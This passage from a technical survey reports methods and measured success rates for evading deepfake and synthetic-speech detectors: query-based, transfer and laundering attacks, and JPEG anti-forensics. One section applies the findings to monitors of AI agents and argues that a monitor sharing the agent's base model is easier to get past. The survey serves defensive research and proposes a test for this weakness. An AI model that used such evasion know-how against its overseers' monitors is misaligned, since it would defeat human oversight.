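| Gradient | None | 99.9%, then 58.5% | 98.2%, then 92.7% |
| Gradient, averaged over random processing | None | 99.9%, then 98.2% | 99.7%, then 99.5% |
| Scores | 985 | 94.7%, then 63.7% | 85.9%, then 78.2% |
| Scores, averaged over random processing | 2,153 | 96.2%, then 83.9% | 86.4%, then 78.3% |

To make the changes survive compression, Hussain and colleagues randomly blurred, shifted and resized each frame and added noise to it during the attack, then looked for a change that worked on average across these versions. This nearly cancelled the effect of compression on the gradient attack, but also roughly tripled the size of the changes, from about 1 step out of 255 to about 3 for XceptionNet. When the changes to frames shown to XceptionNet were equal in size, 85% of compressed frames passed the detector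 with the averaging and 75% without it, so much of the improvement came from altering the frames more.

A detector that examined seven consecutive frames together was no safer from an attacker who had its parameters. Every fake passed when uncompressed, and every fake also passed after compression if the attacker used the averaging. The detector caught more fakes when the attacker had only its scores. Then 88% passed uncompressed and 24% passed after compression, or 51% with the averaging.

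Neekhara, Dolhansky and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Threats to DeepFake Detection*, attacked detectors from the three best teams in a large public competition. With access to the parameters, they made each detector misclassify every test video it had originally classified correctly. They also made a single pattern for each detector that had the same effect when added to every frame of any fake video, though it was easier to see. Once someone has made such a pattern, others can copy it without the parameters or any technical skill.

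### What scores reveal

An attacker without the parameters can still estimate the gradient. Changing one colour value at a time and watching the score would take 150,528 queries for a single step on a small colour image. Hussain and colleagues used far fewer queries. They added random noise to a frame, subtracted the same noise from the original frame, and compared the two scores. The difference shows whether adding that noise moves the score the way the attacker wants, and combining several comparisons gives a rough gradient. Their attacker also knew which software the detector used to locate faces.

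Even so, at 985 queries per frame, a ten-second clip at 30 frames a second would need nearly 300,000 queries. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) treats such attacks as having two budgets, one for the size of the change and one for the number of queries, and counts an attack as failed if the queries run out before the attack succeeds.

An attacker with fewer things to adjust needs fewer queries. *Take Fake as Real* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2024) searches only over the settings of four ordinary effects: blur, JPEG compression, noise and a spot of light. The program tries many combinations at once and moves towards those that the detector scores as least likely to be fake. Detectors have very different weaknesses, so without these scores an attacker would have to guess which detector was in use. On one set of images, a fixed amount of blur and compression got 87% of fakes past one detector and 2%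 past another.

### What bare verdicts reveal

Neekhara and colleagues argue that a service can easily block attacks of this kind by limiting queries and keeping its scores secret. Secrecy does make the search much harder, because an attacker who sees only verdicts can't tell whether a failed attempt came closer than the previous one. The attacker also learns nothing from small changes unless the item is already close to the threshold.

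The attacker therefore has to find the threshold first. Given one item that passes and one that the detector flags, they can submit an item halfway between the two, keep the half in which the verdict changes, and repeat. Ten queries locate the threshold to within about a thousandth of the original distance between the items.

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) develops a theory of evasion by querying a classifier. The attacker has an ideal message, such as the most persuasive version of an advertisement, and any change to it loses some of its value. The attacker wants the version that passes the classifier with the least loss. When the classifier is a weighted sum of continuous features, the attacker starts with a message at the threshold and measures how far each feature has to move before the classifier's decision changes. The shorter the distance, the larger the feature's weight.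 The attacker then changes only the feature with the most weight relative to the loss from changing it. Lowd and Meek proved that this method can bring the loss as close to the minimum as the attacker likes, with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features.

Words are harder, because a message either contains a word or doesn't. Lowd and Meek proved that it can be computationally intractable even to tell whether a particular word ever affects the filter's decision, but the attacker doesn't need to know this. A program can start with a legitimate email that passes the filter and edit it towards the ideal spam message. It undoes any difference from that message that isn't needed to pass, and replaces two differences with one where possible. If every differing word counts equally, the result never has more than twice the smallest number of differences needed to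 pass.

Lowd and Meek tested this on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. When the attacker could use 1,000 words, the median attack took between 9,000 and 25,000 queries, depending on the filter and the word list. With 23,000 words, the median was 119,000 queries for one filter and 261,000 for the other, and the worst case took nearly 6.5 million. The messages that got through never needed more than 50% more word changes than the minimum possible. But in 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the attacker couldn't begin because it never found a first word that changed the verdict. The filters also stayed fixed throughout, and Lowd and Meek left open whether the attacker's knowledge would still be useful if the filters were regularly retrained.

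Image detectors are not weighted sums, so these guarantees don't cover them. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) extended the theory to classifiers for which either the flagged or the passed items form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two members stays inside the set. For these classifiers, the number of queries needed to map the whole boundary can grow exponentially with the number of features, but the number needed to find a small change that evades detection grows only polynomially. A developer therefore can't rely on the boundary being too complicated to learn, because the attacker needs only one good place to cross it.

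Polynomial growth can still mean a large number of queries. At ten queries per feature, measuring 1,000 features takes 10,000 queries, and measuring every number in a small colour image takes 1.5 million. Attacks on image classifiers avoid measuring everything, but according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), those that use only verdicts often need up to tens of thousands of very similar queries. The defender can look for that repetition if the service keeps a record of past submissions. Attackers are also trying to use fewer queries. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) describes a method that does this by using the edges in a picture early on, while the image is still far from the boundary.

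Sometimes the attacker can skip the search. Carlini and Farid point out that a forger who wants any convincing portrait can keep uploading new ones until one passes. If the detector catches 90% of fakes and its misses are independent, this takes ten uploads on average. The forger needs no knowledge of the detector, only a supply of acceptable fakes and enough chances to submit them.

### Steering the generator with scores

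Most of these attacks alter a finished picture. *TIGA* (Du, Bao and colleagues, 2026) alters the process that generates the picture, as Carlini and Farid did with StyleGAN, but without access to the detector's parameters. Its generator is a diffusion model that turns random noise into a face in 50 steps. At each step, the attack predicts the finished face, makes ten pairs of slightly different versions, and submits them to the detector. It then nudges the next step in the direction that the detector scored as more genuine. It uses gradients from three substitute detectors to help choose which directions to try. The attack makes 1,000 queries per face.

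TIGA got 100% of faces past each of four detectors, all of which had been over 95% accurate. This was only slightly better than the method of Xie and colleagues, which managed 99.6% with the same number of queries. The gap was larger when Du and colleagues processed the pictures further. After they compressed the pictures to JPEG quality 50, 92% of TIGA's faces got past one detector, compared with 50% of those made with the older method. After they shrank the pictures to a quarter of their size, 91% of TIGA's faces got past another detector, compared with 9% for the older method.

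Du and colleagues attribute this to the timing of the nudges, which are strongest in the early steps. Later steps turn the nudges into features of the face, sometimes a different hair colour or skin tone, and compression and resizing preserve such coarse features better than fine pixel patterns. But the survival rate is also partly due to the detectors' poor handling of processed images. Heavy noise alone made one detector pass every image from an attack that otherwise failed against it in this test. After the images were shrunk, the detector that passed 91% of TIGA's images also passed 85% of those from a crude gradient attack that left visible speckle.

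To use TIGA, an attacker must control the generator and have substitute detectors, as well as access to the target detector's scores. The method can't disguise a particular existing picture. Du and colleagues tested it only on faces from one generator. When they removed the substitutes, the average success rate fell from 100% to 94%. When they instead removed the queries and relied on the substitutes alone, it fell to 83%, and the pictures looked much worse.

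## Evasion by practising on a substitute detector

An attacker who can't query the target detector often enough can practise on a substitute and hope that the result also fools the target. Carlini and Farid used this method to get fakes past a detector they had no access to. Published success rates for such transfer attacks on fake-image detectors range from under 1% to 100%, depending largely on the attack, how similar the substitute is to the target and how the experimenters count successes.

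### Why the same change can fool two detectors

Suppose the substitute and the target both compute a weighted sum of the 150,528 numbers in a small colour image, with weights of equal size. The attacker shifts every number by ε in the direction that lowers the substitute's score. Each shift also lowers the target's score if the two detectors' weights for that number have the same sign, and raises it if the signs differ. If the signs agree for a share p of the numbers, the target's score falls 2p − 1 times as much as it would in a white-box attack.

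At p = 0.51, the effect is only 2% of the white-box effect. But the white-box effect is 150,528 times that of a single shift, so 2% of it is about 3,000 times, compared with about 388 times for random shifts. A change practised on one detector can therefore affect another far more than noise would, even if the two agree only slightly more often than chance.

One reason detectors agree is that those trained on the same fakes tend to learn the same differences between the fakes and genuine pictures. Many of these differences help with detection but are easy to erase, like the faint pixel patterns described earlier, and erasing one works against every detector that relies on it.

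Developers also rarely train a detector from scratch. They usually start with a backbone, a standard network already trained on another task, such as naming the objects in ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. They then adjust its parameters by training it on real and fake images. Two detectors built from the same pretrained backbone start with identical parameters, and both may keep many of the backbone's weaknesses after this further training.

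### Why two studies of transfer disagree

Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) found in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* that transfer attacks work very well. (DUMB is an existing scheme for describing how an attacker's data and model differ from the defender's.) They trained five detectors on FaceForensics++ and attacked each one using its own gradients and those of the other four. They then repeated the test on images from another collection, Celeb-DF. The table gives the attack success rates.

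| Attack | Same detector, FaceForensics++ | Different detector, FaceForensics++ | Same detector, Celeb-DF | Different detector, Celeb-DF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (four gradient steps) | 99.6% | 89.8% | 65.1% | 66.7% |
| FGSM (one gradient step) | 71.7% | 56.5% | 48.4% | 49.2% |
| FPBA (also targets frequency patterns) | 85.8% | 59.9% | 45.5% | 51.5% |

In the last column, the substitute and the target had different architectures but the same training data, because Serrano and colleagues had trained all five detectors on FaceForensics++. Only the attacked images came from elsewhere. In the third column, the attacker had the target's own gradients, which normally give almost complete success, yet PGD's rate was only 65.1%. Something other than poor transfer must have lowered it, and switching to a different detector on the same images didn't lower it any further.

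Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, found much lower rates of transfer between detectors. They built 60 detectors from every combination of six backbones, two kinds of pretraining (ImageNet or face recognition) and five sets of training fakes. For each detector, they used two attacks, AutoAttack and CW-EOT, to alter 2,000 fake images, then tested the altered images on the other 59. Both attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time on the detector they were prepared on, but on the others AutoAttack averaged 7.21% and CW-EOT 19.52%.

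Mamede and colleagues then compared pairs of detectors that shared one characteristic with pairs that didn't, holding the other characteristics fixed. Each shared characteristic raised the success rate by the following number of percentage points.

| What substitute and target share | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Kind of pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training fakes | 3.2 | 19.0 |
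| Only the broad family of network | 3.7 | 7.1 |

The difference between the columns may come from how CW-EOT works. Like one of Hussain and colleagues' attacks, it averages over random processing of the image, and it also aims to pass the substitute by a margin. Together, these probably rule out many changes that depend on the exact details of one network and favor those that disturb features several networks have learned. Mamede and colleagues didn't compare the detectors' gradients or internal features, so this explanation is a guess.

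The two studies probably disagree mainly because they used different sets of detectors. Serrano and colleagues' detectors were all trained on the same data and followed recipes from one public toolkit, DeepfakeBench, which builds most of them around the same network, Xception. In Mamede and colleagues' collection, each target has 59 possible substitutes, and only five of them have a different backbone but the same pretraining and training fakes. The low averages come mostly from pairs that differ in several ways at once.

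The choice of attack also matters, although both studies allowed changes of about the same size (9 steps out of 255 in one and 8 in the other). When Serrano and colleagues tried their attacks on a different detector, PGD beat the single-step attack by 33 points. Serrano and colleagues also counted every attacked image that the target misclassified, including any it would have misclassified without the attack, while Mamede and colleagues counted only fakes that the target had caught before the attack.

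### One attempt or many

The average success rate across substitutes applies to an attacker who picks one at random and gets a single attempt. Mamede and colleagues also considered an attacker who uses both attacks on each of the other 59 detectors to make 118 versions of the image, and needs only one to pass. The success rate then rises to 96.37%.

Repeated attempts would produce most of this rise anyway. If 59 attempts each had an independent 7.21% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 99% of the time. The measured figure for AutoAttack alone was 91.90%.

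In a stricter test, Mamede and colleagues excluded substitutes that had the target's backbone or whose training data contained all of the target's fakes. This left 30 or 40 substitutes per target, and the success rate was still 64.48%. Some of those substitutes had the same kind of pretraining as the target, so even this attacker had some knowledge of the target. The detectors were also not very strong, averaging an AUC of 0.75 on a mixture of all the types of fake, and each configuration was trained only once.

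The 96% and 64% are upper limits, because the attacker has to find out which version passes. They can do this by uploading the versions one after another, if the service allows that many attempts. If the defender blocks an account after one flagged upload, the 7% or 20% figure is closer, unless the attacker knows which public backbone and data the defender used. Serrano and colleagues' 90% is more relevant to a defender who built a detector using a published method.

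### The AADD-2025 challenge

In these studies the experimenters controlled both the substitutes and the targets. In 2025 IPLAB, a laboratory at the University of Catania, ran a competition, AADD-2025, that hid two of the four target detectors from the attackers until the final evaluation. The teams received 1,403 fake images and the other two detectors, both convolutional networks, which analyze a picture by combining local patterns. One of the hidden detectors was a vision transformer, which relates distant parts of a picture more directly, and the other was a convolutional network that analyzed frequencies instead of pixels.

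The score for each submission was

score = sum over detectors and images of SSIM × (1 if the altered image passes, otherwise 0).

SSIM measures how similar the altered image is to the original, with 1 meaning identical. The highest possible score was therefore 4 × 1,403 = 5,612. A team could score close to 2,806 by fooling both released detectors every time with almost no visible change, even if it never fooled a hidden one. None of the 13 ranked teams reached 2,806, and the top three scored 2,740, 2,709 and 2,679.

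*Team RoMa @ AADD-2025* (Göller, Graner and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the third-placed team's results. About 98% of the team's images passed each released detector, but only 45 of the 1,403 passed the hidden transformer and 54 passed the frequency detector. The team had trained its own vision transformer of the same design as a substitute, but this barely helped. Göller and colleagues suspect that differences in training were the reason, since the hidden detectors had also been trained on an additional collection of real faces. Larger changes to the images transferred somewhat better. Five of the 710 low-quality images, which the team altered very slightly, passed the hidden transformer, compared with 40 of the 693 high-quality images, which it altered more.

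*MIG-COW* (Seo, Baek and colleagues, 2025) describes the second-placed team's method, which is designed to combine what several substitutes have in common with what is particular to each. For every substitute, the method averages the gradients along a path from a black image to the fake. It then averages these results across substitutes and mixes that average with a direction on which the substitutes agree least. Its best version succeeded 99.96% of the time on the released detectors and 7.16% on the hidden ones.

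The team's submitted version did slightly worse because it used a third substitute, a public vision transformer of the same design as the hidden one. That substitute recognized only about 70% of the challenge's fakes, and including it lowered success against the hidden transformer from 3.5% to 1.5%. A matching design evidently isn't enough if the substitute has learned something different. This is compatible with the large effect of a shared backbone that Mamede and colleagues found, because they held pretraining and training data fixed across the detectors they compared.

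*A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (Pei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning attack. The team converted each fake into a diffusion model's compressed representation, changed that representation, and had the model redraw the picture. When they practised on one released detector and tested on the other, every attack succeeded. An ordinary attack that altered pixels directly, and left the images about equally similar to the originals, succeeded 15% of the time.

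Pei and colleagues don't give success rates for the hidden detectors, but the scores allow an estimate. *Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors*, the organizers' summary (Battiato, Casu and colleagues, 2025), reports SSIM between 0.74 and 0.93 for the top three teams. The second and third teams had about 0.92 and 0.93, so the winners must have had 0.74. Their score of 2,740 would then take about 3,700 successes. At most 2,806 of these can have been on the released detectors, so at least about 900 were on the hidden ones, a success rate of roughly 32%.

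The winners therefore seem to have given up some visual similarity for much better transfer, which earned about the same score as the second team's nearly unchanged images. Battiato and colleagues conclude that attacks on the compressed representation work better than attacks on pixels, and the estimate supports this. They also credit the second team with superior transfer, even against vision transformers, which is hard to reconcile with that team's 1.5%.

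### Language models that choose the attack

Each of these teams decided in advance how to attack, whereas *ARMOR++* (Korgialas, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses AI models to adapt the attack to each image. A model that can interpret pictures describes the face and marks regions where changes might matter. A language model then chooses initial settings for five attacks, which range from slightly warping the picture to altering its frequencies. After each round, it adjusts the settings according to how the substitute detectors responded. Ordinary software scores the results and searches for the best mixture of the five attacks.

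Korgialas and colleagues used three convolutional networks as substitutes and two transformers as targets, with images from the AADD-2025 challenge. The system never queried the targets while preparing an image.

| Attack | Low-quality images, two targets | High-quality images, two targets |
|---|---|---|
| ARMOR++ | 44.3% and 40.8% | 32.1% and 28.7% |
| ARMOR, its predecessor with three attacks and two substitutes | 39.6% and 37.1% | 28.3% and 25.9% |
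| AutoAttack-PGD, the best attack without an AI agent | 19.6% and 18.3% | 14.9% and 13.1% |

ARMOR++ fooled at least one substitute detector on practically every image, but more than half of those images failed to fool the real targets. Many of its images were also visibly altered. Their average SSIM, a measure of similarity to the original, was about 0.7, though AutoAttack-PGD did worse, at about 0.6.

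The language models seem to help. Without the image analysis, the success rate against one target fell from 44.3% to 21.8%, and without the adjustments between rounds it fell to 28.7%. Replacing the search for the best mixture with a plain average lowered it to 10.4%, but that version also used fixed settings, so the drop can't be attributed to the averaging alone. The attack took about 75 seconds per image on one graphics processor, plus seven calls to AI models. Automating the choice of attack is practical for an attacker with many images, but it improved only modestly on the predecessor, which already used language models.

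These success rates are much higher than most of those in the challenge, even though one of the targets had the same design as the challenge's hidden transformer. But Korgialas and colleagues trained the targets themselves on the same images as the substitutes, and started all five detectors from networks pretrained on ImageNet. They acknowledge that the shared pretraining may have helped the attack. The shared training images probably helped too, judging by Mamede and colleagues' results. The 44% is best read as the success rate of an attacker who has the target's training data but not its architecture.

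### Detectors that share a principle

Detectors can also share a weakness because they use the same method, even if they share no training. The reconstruction-based detectors that Demchenko and colleagues attacked all flag an image if a generator's autoencoder can copy it closely. The attacker doesn't need to know which of these detectors is in use, only that an image looks more real to them when the autoencoder copies it less accurately.

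Demchenko and colleagues made one altered version of each image and tested it on three detectors. AEROBLADE measures the difference between an image and its copy. Two later designs, HFI and RDD, correct that measurement for simple backgrounds and other distortions. The corrections helped a little, but changes of 3 or 4 steps out of 255 were generally enough to lower the AUC of all three detectors to 0.5 or below.

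Comparing each image with copies from three autoencoders and using the closest copy didn't solve the problem either. An attack prepared on one autoencoder also worsened the copies from the other two, although the oldest autoencoder was affected least. The experiments covered only 300 generated and 100 real images. Demchenko and colleagues caution that the attack may not work against detectors that use a trained classifier. It may also be weaker when the attacker can't obtain a proprietary generator's autoencoder.

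One part of RDD improved as the attack got stronger. In addition to comparing the image with its copy, the full version checks how well a diffusion model can remove noise from the image's compressed representation. On unaltered images from Midjourney, a commercial generator, this check was almost useless, with an AUC near 0.5. It improved under attack because the changes that spoiled the copy also made the image look less like anything the diffusion model had learned. The effect was large for an attack on the compressed representation but much smaller for one that directly increased the difference between image and copy. An attack on one kind of evidence can leave traces in another, but an attacker who knows about the second check may be able to avoid them.

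### When the monitor and the AI model share a base

None of these experiments tested monitors of AI actions, so applying their results to such monitors is an inference. A monitor built from the same base model as the agent it checks shares the agent's backbone, pretraining and much of its training data. Attacks on image detectors transferred best under these conditions. A disguise that keeps the agent from recognizing harm would therefore be more likely to get past the monitor too. If the base model is public, a user can also download it, practise with full access to its gradients, and submit only the most promising attempts.

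The size of this effect is unknown. Text can't be changed in tiny steps, and training a model as a monitor may change what it responds to more than training an image network as a detector does. A developer could measure the effect by building one monitor from the agent's base model and another from an unrelated one, setting both to the same false positive rate, and testing both with attacks prepared on a third classifier that also uses the agent's base. If the attacks got past the first monitor much more often, the shared base would be a weakness. The test should also measure how often at least one of many attempts succeeds, because the image detectors that resisted attacks from a typical substitute usually failed when attacks from many substitutes were tried.

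## Laundering and the removal of forensic traces

The attackers described so far needed either the detector or a substitute for it. Many fakes get past detectors without either, because someone has compressed, resized or re-recorded the file. Such processing is a form of laundering, and it weakens forensic evidence whether or not anyone intends it to. In anti-forensics, the attacker deliberately removes or forges a particular trace that forensic tools look for.

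### How ordinary processing erases evidence

JPEG compression is one way forensic evidence gets lost. The software divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from broad to very fine. The amount of each pattern is a number called a DCT coefficient, after the discrete cosine transform that computes it. To save space, the software rounds each coefficient to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. With a step of 10, a coefficient of 37 becomes 40 and one of 32 becomes 30. If an image generator's faint pixel pattern had raised a coefficient by 1, this rounding would remove the increase nine times out of ten. The steps are usually largest for the finest wave patterns, where many generators leave their traces.

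Resizing has a similar effect. Halving a picture's width and height replaces each square of four pixels with roughly their average, so a pattern that makes alternate pixels slightly lighter and darker cancels out. Someone can also re-record a fake by photographing it on a screen, or by playing a cloned voice through a loudspeaker into a microphone. The new file has the traces of a real camera or microphone on top of whatever remains of the generator's. A generative model can also redraw the picture. Saberi and colleagues proved that this can make the distributions of watermarked and unwatermarked images overlap.

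Social media platforms process nearly everything that people upload. *Deepfakes in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey of 212 works, explains that a platform's compression, resizing and cropping can suppress the traces of generation and add unrelated traces. Each time someone downloads a video and posts it elsewhere, the processing may remove more of the evidence. The traces of small edits are especially easy to lose. A lip-sync fake changes only the mouth, so most of each frame is authentic, and compression can erase what little evidence there is. Researchers often test detectors on original or moderately compressed videos, so a detector's published accuracy may be higher than its accuracy on a platform.

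The same processing also weakens evidence that a picture is genuine. Tiny flaws in a camera's sensor leave a fixed noise pattern in its photographs, which investigators can use to match a picture to a camera. *Recent Advances in Digital Image and Video Forensics, Anti-forensics and Counter Anti-forensics* (Al-Fehani and Al-Kuwari, 2024) describes a test on more than a million images in which the method worked well but got less accurate as image quality fell. The paper also cites another study, which concluded that the method is not viable for pictures shared on social media.

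### Tools made from public advice

An attacker can choose the processing instead of leaving it to a platform. In *WildFakeToolBench*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how far someone with no forensic training could get this way. They collected advice on avoiding detection and on ordinary editing from 220 public web pages, including forum threads and photography blogs. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, turned the advice into 156 small programs that make edits such as adjusting colours, resizing pictures or imitating film grain. None of the programs needs a graphics processor, and the researchers didn't use any detector's responses to write them or choose their settings.

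They tried the tools on 105 images from five generators. For each tool and image, the language model proposed five settings, and the researchers discarded any version with an SSIM (the similarity measure used in the AADD-2025 challenge) below 0.75. A tool succeeded if at least one remaining version passed a detector that had caught the original. They also tested attackers who can try every combination of several tools. Four tools allow up to 75 versions of each image.

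| Detector | Fakes caught before processing, out of 105 | Average success rate of a tool | Success rate of the best tool | Success rate with the best set of four tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeVLM | 101 | 3.2% | 45.5% | 92.1% |
| SIDA-13B | 99 | 4.8% | 25.3% | 68.7% |
| FakeShield | 64 | 11.6% | 46.9% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 72 | 21.9% | 66.7% | 87.3% |
| CommForensics | 48 | 21.8% | 95.8% | 100% |
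| AIDE | 85 | 23.1% | 100% | 100% |

Most tools had very little effect on the two detectors that had caught the most fakes. The best tool did much better, but which tool was best depended on the detector. A program that imitates printing and scanning a picture got 25.3% of fakes past SIDA-13B but only 4% past FakeVLM. An attacker who doesn't know the detector should therefore expect roughly the average success rate, which already allows up to five attempts per image.

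For every detector, the best tool also beat the best of six standard effects from the research literature, such as noise and blur. The strongest standard effect got 6.9% of fakes past FakeVLM, compared with 45.5% for the best tool. The comparison somewhat favors the tools, since there were 156 of them and only six standard effects. Still, a developer who tested FakeVLM only with the standard effects would have greatly overestimated its robustness.

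With eight tools and up to 1,275 versions per image, more than 80% of the fakes had at least one version that passed as real, whichever detector was used. Li, Jiang and colleagues describe this as a worst case. They had chosen the eight tools for their success on the same images, and a real attacker would still have to find the version that passes. Applying more tools to the same picture didn't always help. The most effective chain had three tools against SIDA-13B and four against FakeVLM. Longer chains also distort the picture more. About four in five versions made with two tools met the similarity limit, but only about two in five made with eight did.

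The SSIM limit of 0.75 is fairly loose. It is close to the estimated average for the winning team in AADD-2025, and it doesn't guarantee that a picture still looks natural. All the test images were generated, so the results don't show how the detectors would treat genuine photographs after the same editing. A developer who lowers the detection threshold to catch edited fakes may start flagging edited photographs too. CommForensics missed 57 of the 105 fakes before any processing, so many forgers wouldn't need a tool to evade it.

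### Laundered speech

Detectors of synthetic speech are also vulnerable to ordinary processing. *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* (Uddin, Farooq and Malik, 2025) compares twelve detectors on five public collections of recordings. Six analyze the sound wave directly, and the other six analyze a spectrogram, which shows how strong each frequency is at each moment. The table shows the average AUC for each group.

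| Processing | Detectors that use the sound wave | Detectors that use a spectrogram |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Shifting the pitch | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Smoothing with a median filter | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Adding noise | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Storing the sound less precisely | 0.60 | 0.43 |

The spectrogram detectors were better than the sound-wave detectors on unprocessed speech but worse after every kind of processing. They may have relied more on fine detail, which is useful in clean recordings but easy to lose. Laundering left most of the average AUCs near 0.5, the level expected by chance. PGD, an attack that used the detectors' gradients, instead lowered the average AUC of the sound-wave detectors to 0.09, far below chance.

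It is unclear how many of the laundered recordings would still have been useful to an attacker. Uddin and colleagues shifted the pitch by one, five or twelve semitones. Twelve semitones is a full octave, and a cloned voice shifted that far would no longer sound like the person it imitates. They checked the sound quality only for the one-semitone shift and the weakest smoothing and noise. The table therefore doesn't show how well the detectors handle laundering that keeps the voice convincing.

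Processing can also help a detector. Median filtering raised one sound-wave detector's average AUC from 0.83 to 0.91, perhaps because the filter left its own trace, which the detector associated with fakes.

One remedy is to include laundered recordings in the training data. *Augmentation through Laundering Attacks for Audio Spoof Detection* (2024) treats a recording found in the wild as a clean one that has picked up noise, echo or compression. The researchers took a random 10% of the training files from ASVspoof 5, a public collection of real and fake speech, and made nine processed copies of each. Five had added noise, and the others had reverberation, recompression, resampling or a filter that removes high frequencies. They then trained a standard detector, AASIST, on the original files and the copies. When genuine and fake speech both go through the same processing, a detector can't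 use the processing to tell them apart and has to rely on evidence that survives it.

Uddin and colleagues also trained four of their best detectors on laundered recordings and gradient attacks. The average AUC under attack rose to 0.76 for the two sound-wave detectors and 0.83 for the two spectrogram detectors. Before this training, the same detectors had averaged about 0.81 and 0.89 on unprocessed speech. The training therefore recovered some of the lost performance, but it can't restore evidence that the processing has destroyed.

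### Making a real photograph look synthetic

Laundering can also add false evidence to a genuine picture. Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of image generators, uses an autoencoder to convert pictures into a compressed representation and back. Users can supply a photograph and choose how strongly the generator changes it. At a strength of zero, the software only encodes and decodes the photograph. The result looks almost identical to the original, but every pixel comes from the generator's decoder.

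Mandelli, Bestagini and Tubaro (2024), in *When Synthetic Traces Hide Real Content*, did this to about 1,000 photographs of real faces, using four versions of Stable Diffusion. A detector trained to separate real faces from synthetic ones classified the great majority of the copies as synthetic.

The detector was right in a narrow sense, since a generator's software had produced the pixels, but the people in the photographs were real. Mandelli and colleagues warn that someone could launder photographs of real abuse, and that investigators who trusted the detector might then take the victims for computer-generated people and give the case less attention. Laundering also weakens the evidence against actual fakes, because if a real photograph can carry a generator's traces, those traces no longer prove that the scene is invented. A forger can claim that a fake is a genuine picture that someone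 laundered. The text detector that stored everything a model wrote had a similar problem with paraphrased student essays.

Laundered photographs differ from fully synthetic images. Mandelli and colleagues compared their frequency spectra, which show how much coarse and fine detail an image contains. The spectra of laundered copies closely resembled those of real photographs, apart from a few sharp peaks left by the autoencoder's resizing steps. Images that most versions of Stable Diffusion generated from text had more spread-out spectra. A second detector could therefore separate laundered photographs from fully synthetic images among those the first had flagged as synthetic, with an AUC of 0.994. At its preset threshold, it correctly identified 94.8% of laundered photographs and misclassified 2.9% of fully synthetic images as laundered.

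Further processing made the second detector less reliable. When Mandelli and colleagues halved the width and height of the images, the AUC fell only to 0.970, but the share of laundered photographs the detector recognized fell from 94.8% to 62.2%. It still ranked the images well, but their scores had shifted, so the old threshold missed many of the laundered photographs. An investigator who doesn't know how a picture has been processed wouldn't know which threshold to use instead. The experiments also covered only a strength of zero. Mandelli and colleagues left the harder case, in which the generator changes the photograph slightly, for later work.

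Laundering also made it harder to tell which camera model had taken a picture. A network that identified the right one of 28 models for 96% of photographs was right for only 39% to 57% after laundering, depending on the version of Stable Diffusion. Much of the evidence about the camera must still have survived, because choosing at random among 28 models would be right less than 4% of the time. Mandelli and colleagues nevertheless compare accuracy of around 50% to a random guess.

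### Several rounds over one trace

Compression destroys some evidence, but it also leaves a trace. In a photograph that has never been compressed, DCT coefficients take all sorts of values. After compression with a step of 10, they cluster around 0, 10, 20 and so on, with gaps between. The clusters remain even if someone resaves the picture in an uncompressed format. An investigator who finds them knows the picture is not an untouched original. If the clusters differ between two parts of the picture, one part may have come from somewhere else.

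Stamm and Liu (2011), in *Anti-Forensics of Digital Image Compression*, developed a way to hide this trace. Their method adds random noise to the coefficients, so that those at 20, for example, spread out between 15 and 25. They choose the amounts of noise so that the coefficients as a whole follow a smooth curve again. A second step smooths the faint edges that compression leaves between neighboring blocks. An investigator who checks only how often each coefficient value occurs will find nothing wrong.

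Barni and Tondi's theoretical defender also looked only at frequencies, so it had the same weakness. The noise fills the gaps, but it is unrelated to the content of the picture, so it makes the picture grainier. Valenzise, Tagliasacchi and Tubaro (2011), in *Countering JPEG anti-forensics*, recompressed a suspect picture at a range of quality settings and measured how noisy each result was. If the new step is 10, the same as the original, every coefficient between 15 and 25 returns to 20 and the added noise disappears. If the new step is much smaller, most of the noise stays. How the noise changes across the settings therefore reveals both the attack and the original compression setting. The method detected 97% of the forged images.

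In a later paper, *Revealing the trace of JPEG Compression Anti-Forensics* (2013), Valenzise and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 93%, or more than 99% excluding nearly lossless compression, where the steps are tiny and an attacker needs to add very little noise. In *The cost of JPEG compression anti-forensics* (2011), they had examined whether an attacker could make the noise less visible. A version of the attack designed to preserve visual quality didn't completely hide the forgery, and they concluded that such methods "are bound to leave characteristic traces".

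But this detector looked only for the noise. Li, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *Identification of Image Operations Based on Steganalytic Features*, tested it on 10,000 photographs, first with the noise alone and then with the smoothing step added. They also tested a second specialized detector and two general sets of image measurements, SPAM and SRM. The table shows the accuracy of each when the compression quality varied at random. Half of the test pictures were untouched originals, so guessing would give 50%.

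| Detection method | Noise only | Noise and smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Valenzise and colleagues' detector | 74.5% | 50.0% |
| Second specialized detector | 89.6% | 63.7% |
| SPAM measurements | 88.5% | 99.8% |
| SRM measurements | 96.4% | 99.97% |

Even with the noise alone, Valenzise and colleagues' detector did worse here than in their own tests. This was partly because many of the pictures had high compression quality, and the detector was only 58.5% accurate at a quality setting of 95. But it was still only 88.8% accurate at a setting of 75, so something else, perhaps the choice of photographs, must also have mattered. After the smoothing step, the detector did no better than chance.

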